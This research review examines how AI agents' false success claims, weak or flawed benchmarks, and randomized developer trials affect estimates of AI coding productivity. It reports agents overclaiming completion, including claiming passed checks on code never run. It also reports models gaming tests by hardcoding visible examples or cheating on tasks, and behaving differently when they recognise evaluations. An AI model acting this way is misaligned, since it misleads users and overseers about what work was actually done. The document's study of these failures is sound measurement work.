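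Anthropic also ran an audit of about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, in which one AI model probed another and a third scored the behaviour. One score covers "false completion claims", defined as calling a task complete, successful or verified when it is not. Mythos 5.1 did better on this score than earlier models. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Anthropic says the audit may miss behaviour that appears in very long sessions, work with several agents and impossible tasks. Greenblatt finds overselling most common in long, difficult work, so the audit may miss much of it.

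A second concern is that models may behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, the newer Mythos 5.2 showed internal signs of treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. If the awareness makes models more honest, falling audit scores exaggerate the improvement in ordinary use. Greenblatt noticed a similar gap with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which seemed much more misaligned in practice than their system cards had suggested.

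The choice of test can matter more than the choice of model. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's reading of the June card, Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code at a rate of 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet in OverclaimBench, Fable 5 explicitly claimed full coverage in 73.6% of its incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues found in their subagent experiment that when models in the Claude and GPT families had left files unread, the more capable ones were about as likely to mislead as the weaker ones.

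OpenAI's recent disclosures don't suggest that overstatement is declining. Its GPT-5.6 system card lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic, and METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol notes that OpenAI reported a higher rate of attempts to deceive or get around restrictions. In the card, OpenAI advises users to "supervise the agent's work", as quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, which adds verification work for the user.

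Newer models probably make fewer false success claims per task, largely because they fail less often. There is much less evidence that agents have become more likely to admit failure when they do fail, and most of it comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

### What a changing rate does to a trend

A constant false-claim share f does little harm to a comparison over time. If 20% of claimed successes are false in both years and the number of claims doubles, the number of real successes doubles too. Both totals are too high, but the growth rate is right. When f changes from f₁ to f₂, the growth factors are related by

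real growth = claimed growth × (1 − f₂) / (1 − f₁).

Suppose claimed successes double from 100 to 200. If the share of claims that are false, f, falls from 30% to 10%, real successes rise from 70 to 180, a factor of about 2.6, so the growth in claims understates the progress. If f instead rises from 10% to 30%, real successes rise from 90 to 140, a factor of about 1.6, and the growth in claims overstates it. A rising bias of this kind is one possible reason maintainer-approved work has grown more slowly than benchmark scores.

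The share of claimed successes that are false, f, can change even when an agent's reporting habits don't. Suppose an agent always reports 40% of its failures as successes, and its real success rate on the same tasks improves from 40% to 90%. Its claimed successes rise from 64 to 94 per 100 attempts, a gain of 47%, while its real successes rise by 125%. The claimed gain understates the real one because false claims inflated the earlier count more. But people tend to give better agents harder work, which lowers the success rate and raises f again. A company's figures could then show no change in f even as its agents improved.

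Scoring rules can have a similar effect. METR estimates how long a task an agent can handle, measured by the time a human would need. According to a July 2026 eWeek report, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers the higher figure too high for its test to measure reliably. Cheating on a task differs from misreporting the result, but both can turn a failure into a recorded success. An earlier model that rarely cheated would score about the same under either rule, so if later models cheated more, counting cheating as success would make that increase look like a large gain in ability.

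Correcting for f requires measuring it accurately in each period, but the share of false reports that are caught can also change. METR warns that if future models show far fewer signs of misbehaviour, they may have learned to evade detection. If false reports became harder to catch without becoming rarer, measured f would fall while real f stayed the same, and the formula above would add progress that had not occurred.

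## How far do benchmark scores overstate usable work?

Benchmarks that run their own tests don't rely on the agent's claims, but unfinished work can still pass those tests. METR asked open-source maintainers to review solutions that had passed a benchmark's tests, and the maintainers would have merged fewer than four in ten. They also rejected some human work that their projects had already merged. After METR adjusted for that, a little over half of the passing solutions were good enough to merge.

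### How unfinished work passes the tests

METR used SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 problems come from resolved issues in Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the agent sees the issue and the code but not the tests.

Suppose an issue describes a program that crashes on dates with no day and on dates with no month, but the tests cover only dates with no day. An agent that fixes only that case has done half the work, but the grader records a success. If the agent writes in its report that dates with no month still crash, a user reading the report would know the job is unfinished, but the agent gets the same score as one that claims to have fixed everything.

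Code can also do everything the issue asks and still be unacceptable to the project, for instance because it duplicates an existing function or ignores the project's conventions. Recorded successes can therefore differ from usable work for three reasons, each of which affects a productivity figure differently.

| Source of the gap | What is wrong | Effect on a score based on hidden tests | Hidden failure? |
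|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | The agent reports work that it did not finish | None, because the grader ignores the report | Yes |
| Weak tests | The tests leave out part of the task, or miss damage elsewhere | Unfinished or broken work counts as a success | Yes |
| Quality standards outside the tests | The code works, but a maintainer would want it rewritten | Work that needs revision counts as a success | No |

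Code with poor style can still do what the user asked, so poor style isn't strictly a hidden failure. Fixing it takes time, though, so a productivity estimate should add those hours rather than count the task as failed.

### What maintainers would have merged

In a study published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests covering 95 issues and decided whether to merge each one or ask for changes. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the pull requests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good work.

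The maintainers also reviewed 47 reference patches, which are changes that people had written for these issues and the projects had merged. METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from people. The maintainers accepted 68% of the reference patches.

The maintainers thus turned down about a third of the work that their own projects had once accepted. Reviewers disagree, and a project's standards can change. To allow for this, METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by the human one:

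adjusted rate = share of agent solutions accepted / share of human patches accepted.

If maintainers accept a model's solutions to 34% of all the issues it attempted, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. METR assumed that maintainers would refuse any solution that had failed the tests.

On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The counts of passing solutions imply an average benchmark score of about 56%, so maintainers would have merged about 21% of all attempts before adjustment and a little over 30% after it. If each pass counts as a claim of success, about 63% of the claims were false according to the maintainers' unadjusted decisions, and about 43% after adjustment.

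The adjusted gap is better for comparing agents with people because it applies the same standard to both. The unadjusted gap is closer to what a team would experience in review, where someone has to deal with every rejection, including the inconsistent ones.

The 68% baseline comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's error margins don't account for this uncertainty. Over that range, the adjusted gap would run from about 18 to 30 points. Maintainers may also have recognised patches that their projects had merged, which would make the baseline too high and the adjusted results for the agents too low.

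METR also tried a more lenient standard, asking maintainers how much progress each solution made toward something they could merge and counting those above 80% as successes. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The agents' scores were still roughly half of their benchmark scores, so maintainers rejecting nearly finished work doesn't fully explain the gap.

### Why maintainers refused solutions that passed

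Maintainers refused some solutions mainly because they did not properly fix the issue, some because they broke other code, and others because they were badly written or ignored the project's standards, even though they worked. Only the first two groups are hidden failures, which the tests were too weak to catch.

The mix of failures changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 issues, compared with 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing solutions that didn't do what the issue asked. Claude Opus 4 passed on 60 issues, yet maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its work. Most of its progress was on issues where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests and Claude Opus 4 passed them with poorly written code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, an area where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

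The nine extra issues that Opus 4 passed were real progress, but they would have added little to a count of merged work. A company that used the benchmark to predict its output with the new model would have overestimated it, even if all the agent's reports had been accurate.

The trend over time is less certain than the size of the gap. METR estimates that the adjusted rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but the standard error is 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn alone, the adjusted rate rose faster than the benchmark score, though the gap itself appeared in all three projects.

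The gap can also widen while passing the tests remains just as reliable a sign of good work. Suppose that 43% of every model's passing solutions are unacceptable. As the benchmark score rises from 32% for the oldest model to 66% for the newest, the gap would grow from about 14 points to about 29, which is faster than the widening METR observed. The benchmark would then overstate the amount of usable work at every date but measure its growth rate correctly, as with any constant share of false claims.

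METR warns against reading the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The tasks were also small, with human fixes changing about 17 lines on average. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old, so subtracting 24 points from a current model's score would not give a reliable estimate of its real success rate.

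The review differed from normal practice in other ways, too. Maintainers couldn't run the project's automated checks, though METR told them the solutions had passed a grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, even though many projects require tests. This probably made them more lenient toward the agents than usual.

### Tests that reject good work and answers that models remember

Tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create, and urged other developers to do the same. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%).

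In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A correct solution that gives the function another name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. One such problem comes from a pull request that fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function. The tests cover all three, but the description given to the agent includes only one.

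These flaws make scores too low. The 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark, so an agent working only from the descriptions would struggle to score much above 84%. METR's gap may also be somewhat too large, because METR assumed that any solution that failed the tests was bad. If the three projects have the same share of flawed problems as the whole benchmark, and every solution that failed on those problems was as good as the human patches, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 8. The true correction is probably much smaller, because when METR's maintainers reviewed failed solutions, they found valid work on only one issue out of 27.

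OpenAI's other objection is that models may have been trained on the answers. The benchmark's problems and their solutions are public, and companies train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns on each problem trying to draw out what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized about it. For some problems, all three models reproduced the human-written fix or exact details of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word.

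Remembering details of the software can help an agent pass a flawed test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows it recalling that a later version of the software introduced that setting. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best published score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). OpenAI did not estimate how much memory raises scores overall, so this comparison shows only that the effect could be as large as the differences people were using the benchmark to measure.

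A solution the model remembers from training works, and a maintainer would probably merge it. But it is a poor guide to how the agent will do on a company's private code, which the model has never seen. METR's maintainers had no way to detect remembered solutions, so the drop from benchmark scores to performance on new work could be larger than 24 points.

OpenAI now recommends a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. Other benchmark families have weaknesses too. In its latest reviews, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and lacked enough information to judge four others (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

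### Passing the visible examples

SWE-bench hides its tests from the agent, but in ordinary development an agent can usually see at least some of the tests and keep changing its code until they pass. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much a customer can infer about the finished product from a high score on visible cases.

The evaluators gave coding agents 25 tasks that involved building or improving other agents. Ten creation tasks started from an empty folder and asked for a new agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. Ten editing tasks asked for new features in an existing product, and five optimization tasks asked for a higher score from an agent that already worked. In the creation and editing tasks, the coding agent could test its work on two example cases and get feedback. The evaluators then froze the work and ran it on six unseen cases. The written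 requirement covered everything in those cases, but the two examples did not. A language model scored the results from 0 to 100 against a rubric.

Eleven creation runs scored at least 90 on the examples at the end of development but averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. In one of these runs, Qwen3.6 wrote a 2,073-line database tool that recognised the two example requests by phrases they contained and ran queries written just for them. The tool scored 96 on the examples but failed all six unseen requests, five of them almost instantly with the message "Unknown case type".

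Choosing the runs with the highest visible scores exaggerates the usual drop on unseen cases, because some of those runs will have scored well on their two examples by luck. Wang and colleagues also rebuilt all ten creation tasks with a different model and a longer time limit for each case. Those builds averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the unseen cases, and the score fell on every task. Part of that drop comes from code fitted to the examples, and part from requirements that no example covered, so the visible tests were too weak to show whether the work was finished.

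The optimization tasks make these causes easier to separate, because their visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. The agents raised their scores by an average of 13.1 points on visible cases and 1.8 on unseen ones. Some of this gap comes from selection, because each agent submitted several versions and the evaluators kept the one with the best visible score. In 19 of 25 runs, that version beat the next best by at most one solved case, so chance often determined which version was kept.

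Many of the failures would have been obvious to anyone who used the product. Of the 270 unseen creation cases with a recorded trace, 157 (58.1%) produced no valid result, nearly all because the program stopped with an error or ran out of time. But reading the code would not have revealed the problem. When a language model graded the source code without running it, products that scored zero on the unseen cases received an average of 44.2 and the others 45.8. (These averages leave out Qwen3.6, which did worst on both measures.)

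Wang and colleagues also compared the agents' final reports on the creation and optimization tasks with the record of what the agents had done. In 40 of the 61 reports, the agent claimed that the work was complete, and the record contradicted nine of these claims. In the other 21, the agent admitted that some or all of the work had failed, and the record contradicted none of these admissions. An admission of failure therefore looks much more reliable than a claim of success, although with only 21 admissions, the true rate of contradicted ones could still be as high as about 13%.

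In four of the six contradicted reports on creation tasks, the agent claimed that code worked or had passed a check when it had never run the code in its final form. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol said that its bug-repair program produced the required output on both examples, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. In another, Qwen3.6 called a web-research agent complete and said that all its citations resolved. One round earlier, both examples had scored 5 out of 100, with feedback that no citations matched.

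The nine contradicted reports are overclaims and make up 22.5% of the completion claims, but a much larger share of the claims were false. Wang and colleagues did not count a report as contradicted merely because the product failed on unseen cases. Only three of the 50 creation runs scored above 50 on those cases, while 23 reported completion. Even if a score above 50 counts as success, at least 20 of the 23 claims were false, so *f* is at least 87%. The record contradicted only six of them. Most of the false claims came from agents whose reports matched their own records but whose evidence was too narrow.

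In 13 of the 33 editing runs that produced anything, the product the agent had modified reported results that its own logs or data contradicted. One documentation tool left four of its five required kinds of output empty on every unseen case, yet reported the run as complete. It also passed all the automatic validity checks, so a company that relied on those checks would have counted every run as a success.

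The exact scores are uncertain because the main comparison includes only one run for each model and task, and repeated runs can differ widely. In a separate study, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 on the same editing task. A language model also did the grading, and in both the creation and editing tasks it belonged to the same family as at least one of the tested models. Neither problem is likely to explain a drop from above 90 to below 10, especially since so many products didn't run at all.

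### Current models on real work

In October 2026, Epoch tested newer models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, which they graded by the standards they apply to employees. Mantell and Stewart report that the test covered six models and 11 tasks. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Hong and colleagues say that any of this work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a human had submitted it.

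A score of 65% here includes partial credit. If each task has ten criteria and an agent always meets six or seven of them, it earns about 65% without finishing a single task. Reading the figure as the share of Epoch's work that AI could take over would count partial credit as completed tasks. The unmet criteria may also be the hardest. For instance, the models were good at suggesting research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

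One of the errors was a false claim that a test suite would be unlikely to catch. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed the finding.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for an employee. So even the models with the highest scores may not produce work that an employer can use without changes.

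The models can still do some of Epoch's work. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has since partly automated that step. Removing the tasks that models can do makes them look less useful than they are. Human work often needs revision too, and METR's maintainers turned down a third of the human patches.

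METR's own tests of current models show a similar contrast. METR publishes its estimates of how long a task agents can handle in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which now draws on a larger set of tasks than the 2025 original. In November 2026, METR published a further update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

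According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of press coverage, METR's update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models continued to improve quickly on tasks where a program can check the answer but did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Scores on checkable tasks are therefore least informative about work that is hard to check, where a false claim of success is also most likely to go unnoticed.

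Even on checkable tasks, an agent can pass without doing the work by exploiting a flaw in the task or its grader. Such runs account for the large difference between METR's two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

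## What do randomized developer studies measure, and which failures do they miss?

A randomized developer study randomly assigns which tasks developers may do with AI, or which model they get, and measures how long the work takes. If an agent falsely reports success and the developer notices, the time spent finding and fixing the failure counts against AI. Benchmarks leave that time out because they score agents working alone. But randomized studies miss failures discovered after the developer has declared the task finished. METR has published three such experiments since 2025. The first found that AI slowed developers down, the second found uncertain signs of a speedup, and the third found that people worked about 1.8 times as fast with a new model as with an older one.

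### The 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues ran the first experiment between February and June 2025. They paid 16 open-source developers $150 an hour to work on projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues to resolve, breaking up any that would take more than about two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for each issue.

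Becker and colleagues defined the tasks before random assignment because AI can change how developers divide their work. An experiment that counts pull requests may show a gain when developers have only split the same work into smaller pieces.

When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could also work without AI, and did so in about 16% of the AI-allowed tasks whose screen recordings Becker and colleagues analysed. The trial therefore measured the effect of having access to AI, whether or not developers used it on a given task.

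The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues then fitted the equation

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε,

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if it wasn't, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The equation's constants are α, β and δ, and ε is whatever variation remains. The change in time due to AI is e^β − 1, which came to +19%, so tasks took longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from +2% to +39%, according to METR (2026). A simple comparison of average times gives a 34% slowdown, but the coin flips happened to assign slightly harder tasks to AI, and the forecasts correct for that.

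Almost nobody had predicted a slowdown. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while 34 economics experts predicted an average cut of 39% and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they thought they needed about 80 minutes with it, but they needed about 119.

Hidden failures can't explain much of this gap, because the developers worked and logged the extra minutes themselves, including the time they spent repairing the AI's mistakes. People can know exactly what an agent got wrong and still misjudge how much time they lost to it, which is a problem for surveys of self-reported gains.

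### Checking and repair on the clock

The developers often had to correct or discard the AI's work. They accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then reverted everything and did it by hand. That hour still counts toward the time for an AI-allowed task.

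Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds to see how developers spent their time. In the 44 tasks that allowed AI and had usable recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. If the 9% holds for all the tasks, the measured slowdown would have been about 8% instead of 19% without the review and cleanup (1.19 × 0.91 ≈ 1.08).

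The 9% is only a rough guide to the time lost to false success claims. It includes some time that developers would have spent reading code even if every report were true. But it may leave out time they spent asking the agent to try again after a failed attempt, because the labels put prompting and debugging in separate categories.

Becker and colleagues also had early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone in these projects, could often write the core of a solution but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's formatting rules. A developer who received such work would see a feature that ran but would still have to finish the work.

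Another contributor usually reviewed each pull request, and the trial counted the time the developer then spent on requested changes, but not the reviewer's time. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on these changes with AI and 9 without. The six-minute difference is about 5% of a typical two-hour task and is not statistically significant. These changes are the trial's only measure of work that the developer considered finished and a colleague didn't. The pull requests written with AI did not appear to be worse, and every developer said they submitted only high-quality ones.

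When the study ended, 27 tasks, about one in nine, had not been reviewed. Becker and colleagues counted them as completed on the developer's word alone and filled in the average time for later changes. As a check, they assumed that the unreviewed tasks in one group needed an hour of changes and those in the other needed none, then reversed the assumption. The slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%. This check covers repair time, but it can't show whether a reviewer would have accepted the work.

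The estimate also excludes any hours spent on abandoned tasks. Developers deliberately dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because they turned out to be too hard. Becker and colleagues reviewed the reasons and found no sign that being allowed or forbidden to use AI led developers to drop tasks.

Comparing times is fair only if both groups deliver equivalent work. With AI allowed, developers wrote 47% more code for each hour they had forecast the work would take, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). They may have done more within each issue, in which case the 19% slowdown would make AI look worse than it was. Or the AI may have written longer code to do the same thing. Developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, which is evidence that expanded tasks did not cause the slowdown.

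How researchers pay developers can affect when failures show up. Becker and colleagues paid by the hour because a bonus for each finished task might have led developers to lower their standards. A developer rushing for a bonus could skip a check and record a shorter time, and any resulting failure would appear only after measurement had ended.

### How far the result generalises

The interval from +2% to +39% reflects chance variation within the trial. It doesn't cover how results would differ in another trial with different developers, projects or tools. A later statistical reanalysis estimated these differences by assuming that AI trials vary as much as trials in other fields. With the variation seen in economics experiments, the average effect across trials could plausibly be anything from 55% less time to 193% more, and the probability that AI slows developers down on average was 72%.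 With the variation seen in medical trials, the range was 37% less to 132% more, and the probability was 79%.

These ranges come mostly from the assumption borrowed from economics, because a single trial can't show how much trials differ from one another. The economics data included only six suitable collections of studies, and some of the reanalysis's other assumptions gave narrower ranges. The estimate for the 2025 trial changed by only a percentage point or two. The 19% is therefore decent evidence about those 16 developers in early 2025, but weak evidence about anyone else. The models they used are also nearly two years old.

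### Developers who don't want to work without AI

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment that METR began in August 2025. It used the same basic method as the first but paid developers $50 an hour. Ten of the 57 developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The data cover 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks.

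| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the data an unreliable guide to AI's current effect for several reasons, most of which concern who took part and which tasks they submitted.

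Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some of those who expected the most from AI did not take part. The lower pay probably contributed. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

Withholding a few tasks can change the result a great deal. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours each without AI and 1.8 hours with it, and the other two take 20 hours each without AI and 2 with it. All ten take 56 hours without AI and 18.4 with it, a saving of 67%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the measured saving is only 10%. That figure is correct for the eight tasks submitted but far too low for all ten.

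This argument depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI will speed up. In the first trial, they predicted the size of the effect badly but were better at ranking tasks. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they forecast a time saving of a third or more, and it slowed them down most where they expected the least help. So the withheld tasks probably had larger speedups than the ones METR observed.

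For these reasons, METR thinks that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup and that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It adds that selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

The hours saved on withheld tasks may still overstate what AI is worth. If a developer would never have spent 20 hours on a task, doing it with AI in 2 hours doesn't save 18 hours. METR also notes that a difference in time may not match a difference in value, because some developers said they chose different kinds of tasks when using agents, favoring ones that suited AI.

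Some developers also failed to complete tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI for them, and one completed none of these tasks. If developers skip the tasks that would take longest without AI, work without AI looks faster than it is. In the first trial, developers left seven tasks unfinished in the group without AI and six in the group with it.

Recording time also became harder. In the first trial, Becker and colleagues could check the developers' own records against the length of their screen recordings, and both measures showed almost the same slowdown on the same tasks (24% and 25%). By the second experiment, developers often started an agent on one task and worked on something else while it ran. If a developer spends 5 minutes writing instructions, works on another task for 30 minutes while the agent runs, and then checks the result for 10 minutes, the first task took either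 15 or 45 minutes, depending on whether the wait counts. A developer who records 45 minutes for the first task and 30 for the other has reported 75 minutes of work in 45 minutes of real time. METR considers the times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

METR's lower bound applies to the time it takes to finish a task, and may not hold once later repairs are included. Some developers told METR that the quality of their final work, such as how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, differed depending on whether they used AI. If the AI-assisted work needed more repair later, the true saving could be smaller than the measured one, even though selection makes the measured saving too small.

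### Two models on the same task

Studies can avoid the problem of developers' reluctance to work without AI by giving everyone AI and varying the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot of this design. All participants had to reduce the running time of the same script, which fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further). METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active human time. Participants couldn't hold back tasks that suited AI, because METR chose the task.

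People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of about 1.8x. This compares one model with another, so it doesn't show how much either model speeds people up compared with working without AI. It also doesn't contradict the smaller effects in the earlier experiments, which compared AI with no AI on many different tasks.

A ratio of this kind also depends on how progress slows over the day. If the group with the older model had almost reached its final result after five hours and then improved very little, the measured speedup would still be 8/4.4, or about 1.8. But for someone satisfied with the slightly worse result, the speedup would be only about 1.1 if the newer model also took about 4.4 hours to get there. The gap between these two figures would be much smaller if the older model's group was still improving steadily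 at the end.

Researchers can time the script in this task themselves, so they don't have to rely on an agent's claim that it is faster. They also need to check that the fine-tuned model is still as good as before, because a script can run faster by skipping part of the training.

METR measured active human work, which includes reading and correcting the agent's output but not the time an agent runs unattended. This measure suits a study of how much labour a model saves, but it is less useful for estimating how soon an employer gets the result or what the computing costs. The pilot also covers only one task, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full studies.

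### Trials that score the work as well as the time

Some experiments count a task as finished only when the work passes a test. Becker and colleagues discuss one by Peng and colleagues (2023), in which developers wrote a basic web server and finished 56% faster with AI. The server had to pass automatic tests, so a participant couldn't finish early by wrongly declaring success. But the developers could see the tests, and Wang and colleagues' experiments showed that code that passes visible test cases can do badly on unseen ones.

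Weber and colleagues (2024) instead measured the rate at which developers met a task's requirements, and found that AI raised it by 65%. A fast but wrong solution gets no credit on this measure, as long as the requirements cover its errors. Both experiments used artificial tasks and older, weaker models, so they provide little evidence about the size of today's speedup.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what developers understood after using AI. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library and gave half of them an AI assistant. The time taken did not differ significantly between the two groups, but the group with AI scored 17% lower on a subsequent test of reading code, debugging and concepts. A study that measured only time would have missed this difference. Weaker understanding probably makes it harder to notice when an agent later makes a false claim about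 the code, though it doesn't mean that the code was wrong.

People who asked the assistant for explanations did much better on the test than people who had it write code. But the participants chose how to use it, so the more capable or curious ones may simply have asked more questions.

None of these designs counts every cost of a failure:

| Design | Time or work it counts | What it leaves out |
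|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 trial | The developer's checking and repair, including changes after review | Reviewers' time, abandoned tasks, defects found after the merge |
| METR's second experiment | The developer's work until the task is complete, including checking | Other people's review, later defects, differences in final quality |
| METR's fixed-task pilot | Active human work during the eight hours, including checking | Unattended agent time, later maintenance of the script |
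| Peng and colleagues | Work until the visible tests pass | Faults outside the tests, later repair |
| Weber and colleagues | Requirements met | Faults outside the requirements, later repair |
| Shen and Tamkin | Time on the learning tasks, and understanding afterwards | Faults found in later use of the code |

Trials of later maintenance have a second developer extend the first developer's code. They can detect some of the faults and poor design that timing the first developer does not reveal.

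METR's 2025 trial didn't count reviewers' time, so it could miss work that AI moves from the author to the reviewer. If an agent saves an author 20 minutes but makes the pull request take 15 minutes longer to review, the team saves only 5 minutes. The trial would have recorded a 20-minute gain, or less if the author had to spend time on changes the reviewer requested.

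## What can self-reported gains tell us?

A developer whose agent saved 20 minutes may never learn that a colleague spent 15 minutes longer on the review. If a survey asks how much AI helped, the developer will answer "20 minutes". People can subtract only the lost time they know about, and a user who accepts a false report of success doesn't know that anything failed. The failure may never be discovered, it may surface weeks after the survey and look like an ordinary bug, or someone else may have to repair it.

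Careless users can therefore report larger gains than careful ones. Suppose Ana and Ben each give an agent ten tasks that would take two hours apiece by hand, and each spends half an hour per task on instructions. Both agents report ten successes, two of them false. Ana spends 15 minutes checking each report and an hour repairing each failure. She finishes 20 hours of work in 9.5 hours and reports a speedup of 2.1x. Ben accepts all ten reports without checking them, finishes in 5 hours, and reports 4x. A colleague later spends four hours on each of Ben's two failures, which brings the total for his tasks to 13 hours and the real speedup to about 1.5x. Ben answered honestly, since he had no way of knowing about those eight hours.

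People also misjudge costs they can see, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did when they thought AI had sped them up.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. One question was about speed, meaning how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. Three were about value:

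- how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them
- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI

The median self-reported speed gain was 3x, while the medians for the value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. One value question covered three dates, and the median answers were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. The 1.3x is close to the speedup that developers in the 2025 trial wrongly believed they had.

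METR defined value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". A team gets no value from a fix that doesn't work, so this definition should exclude false successes, but respondents can exclude only the ones they know about.

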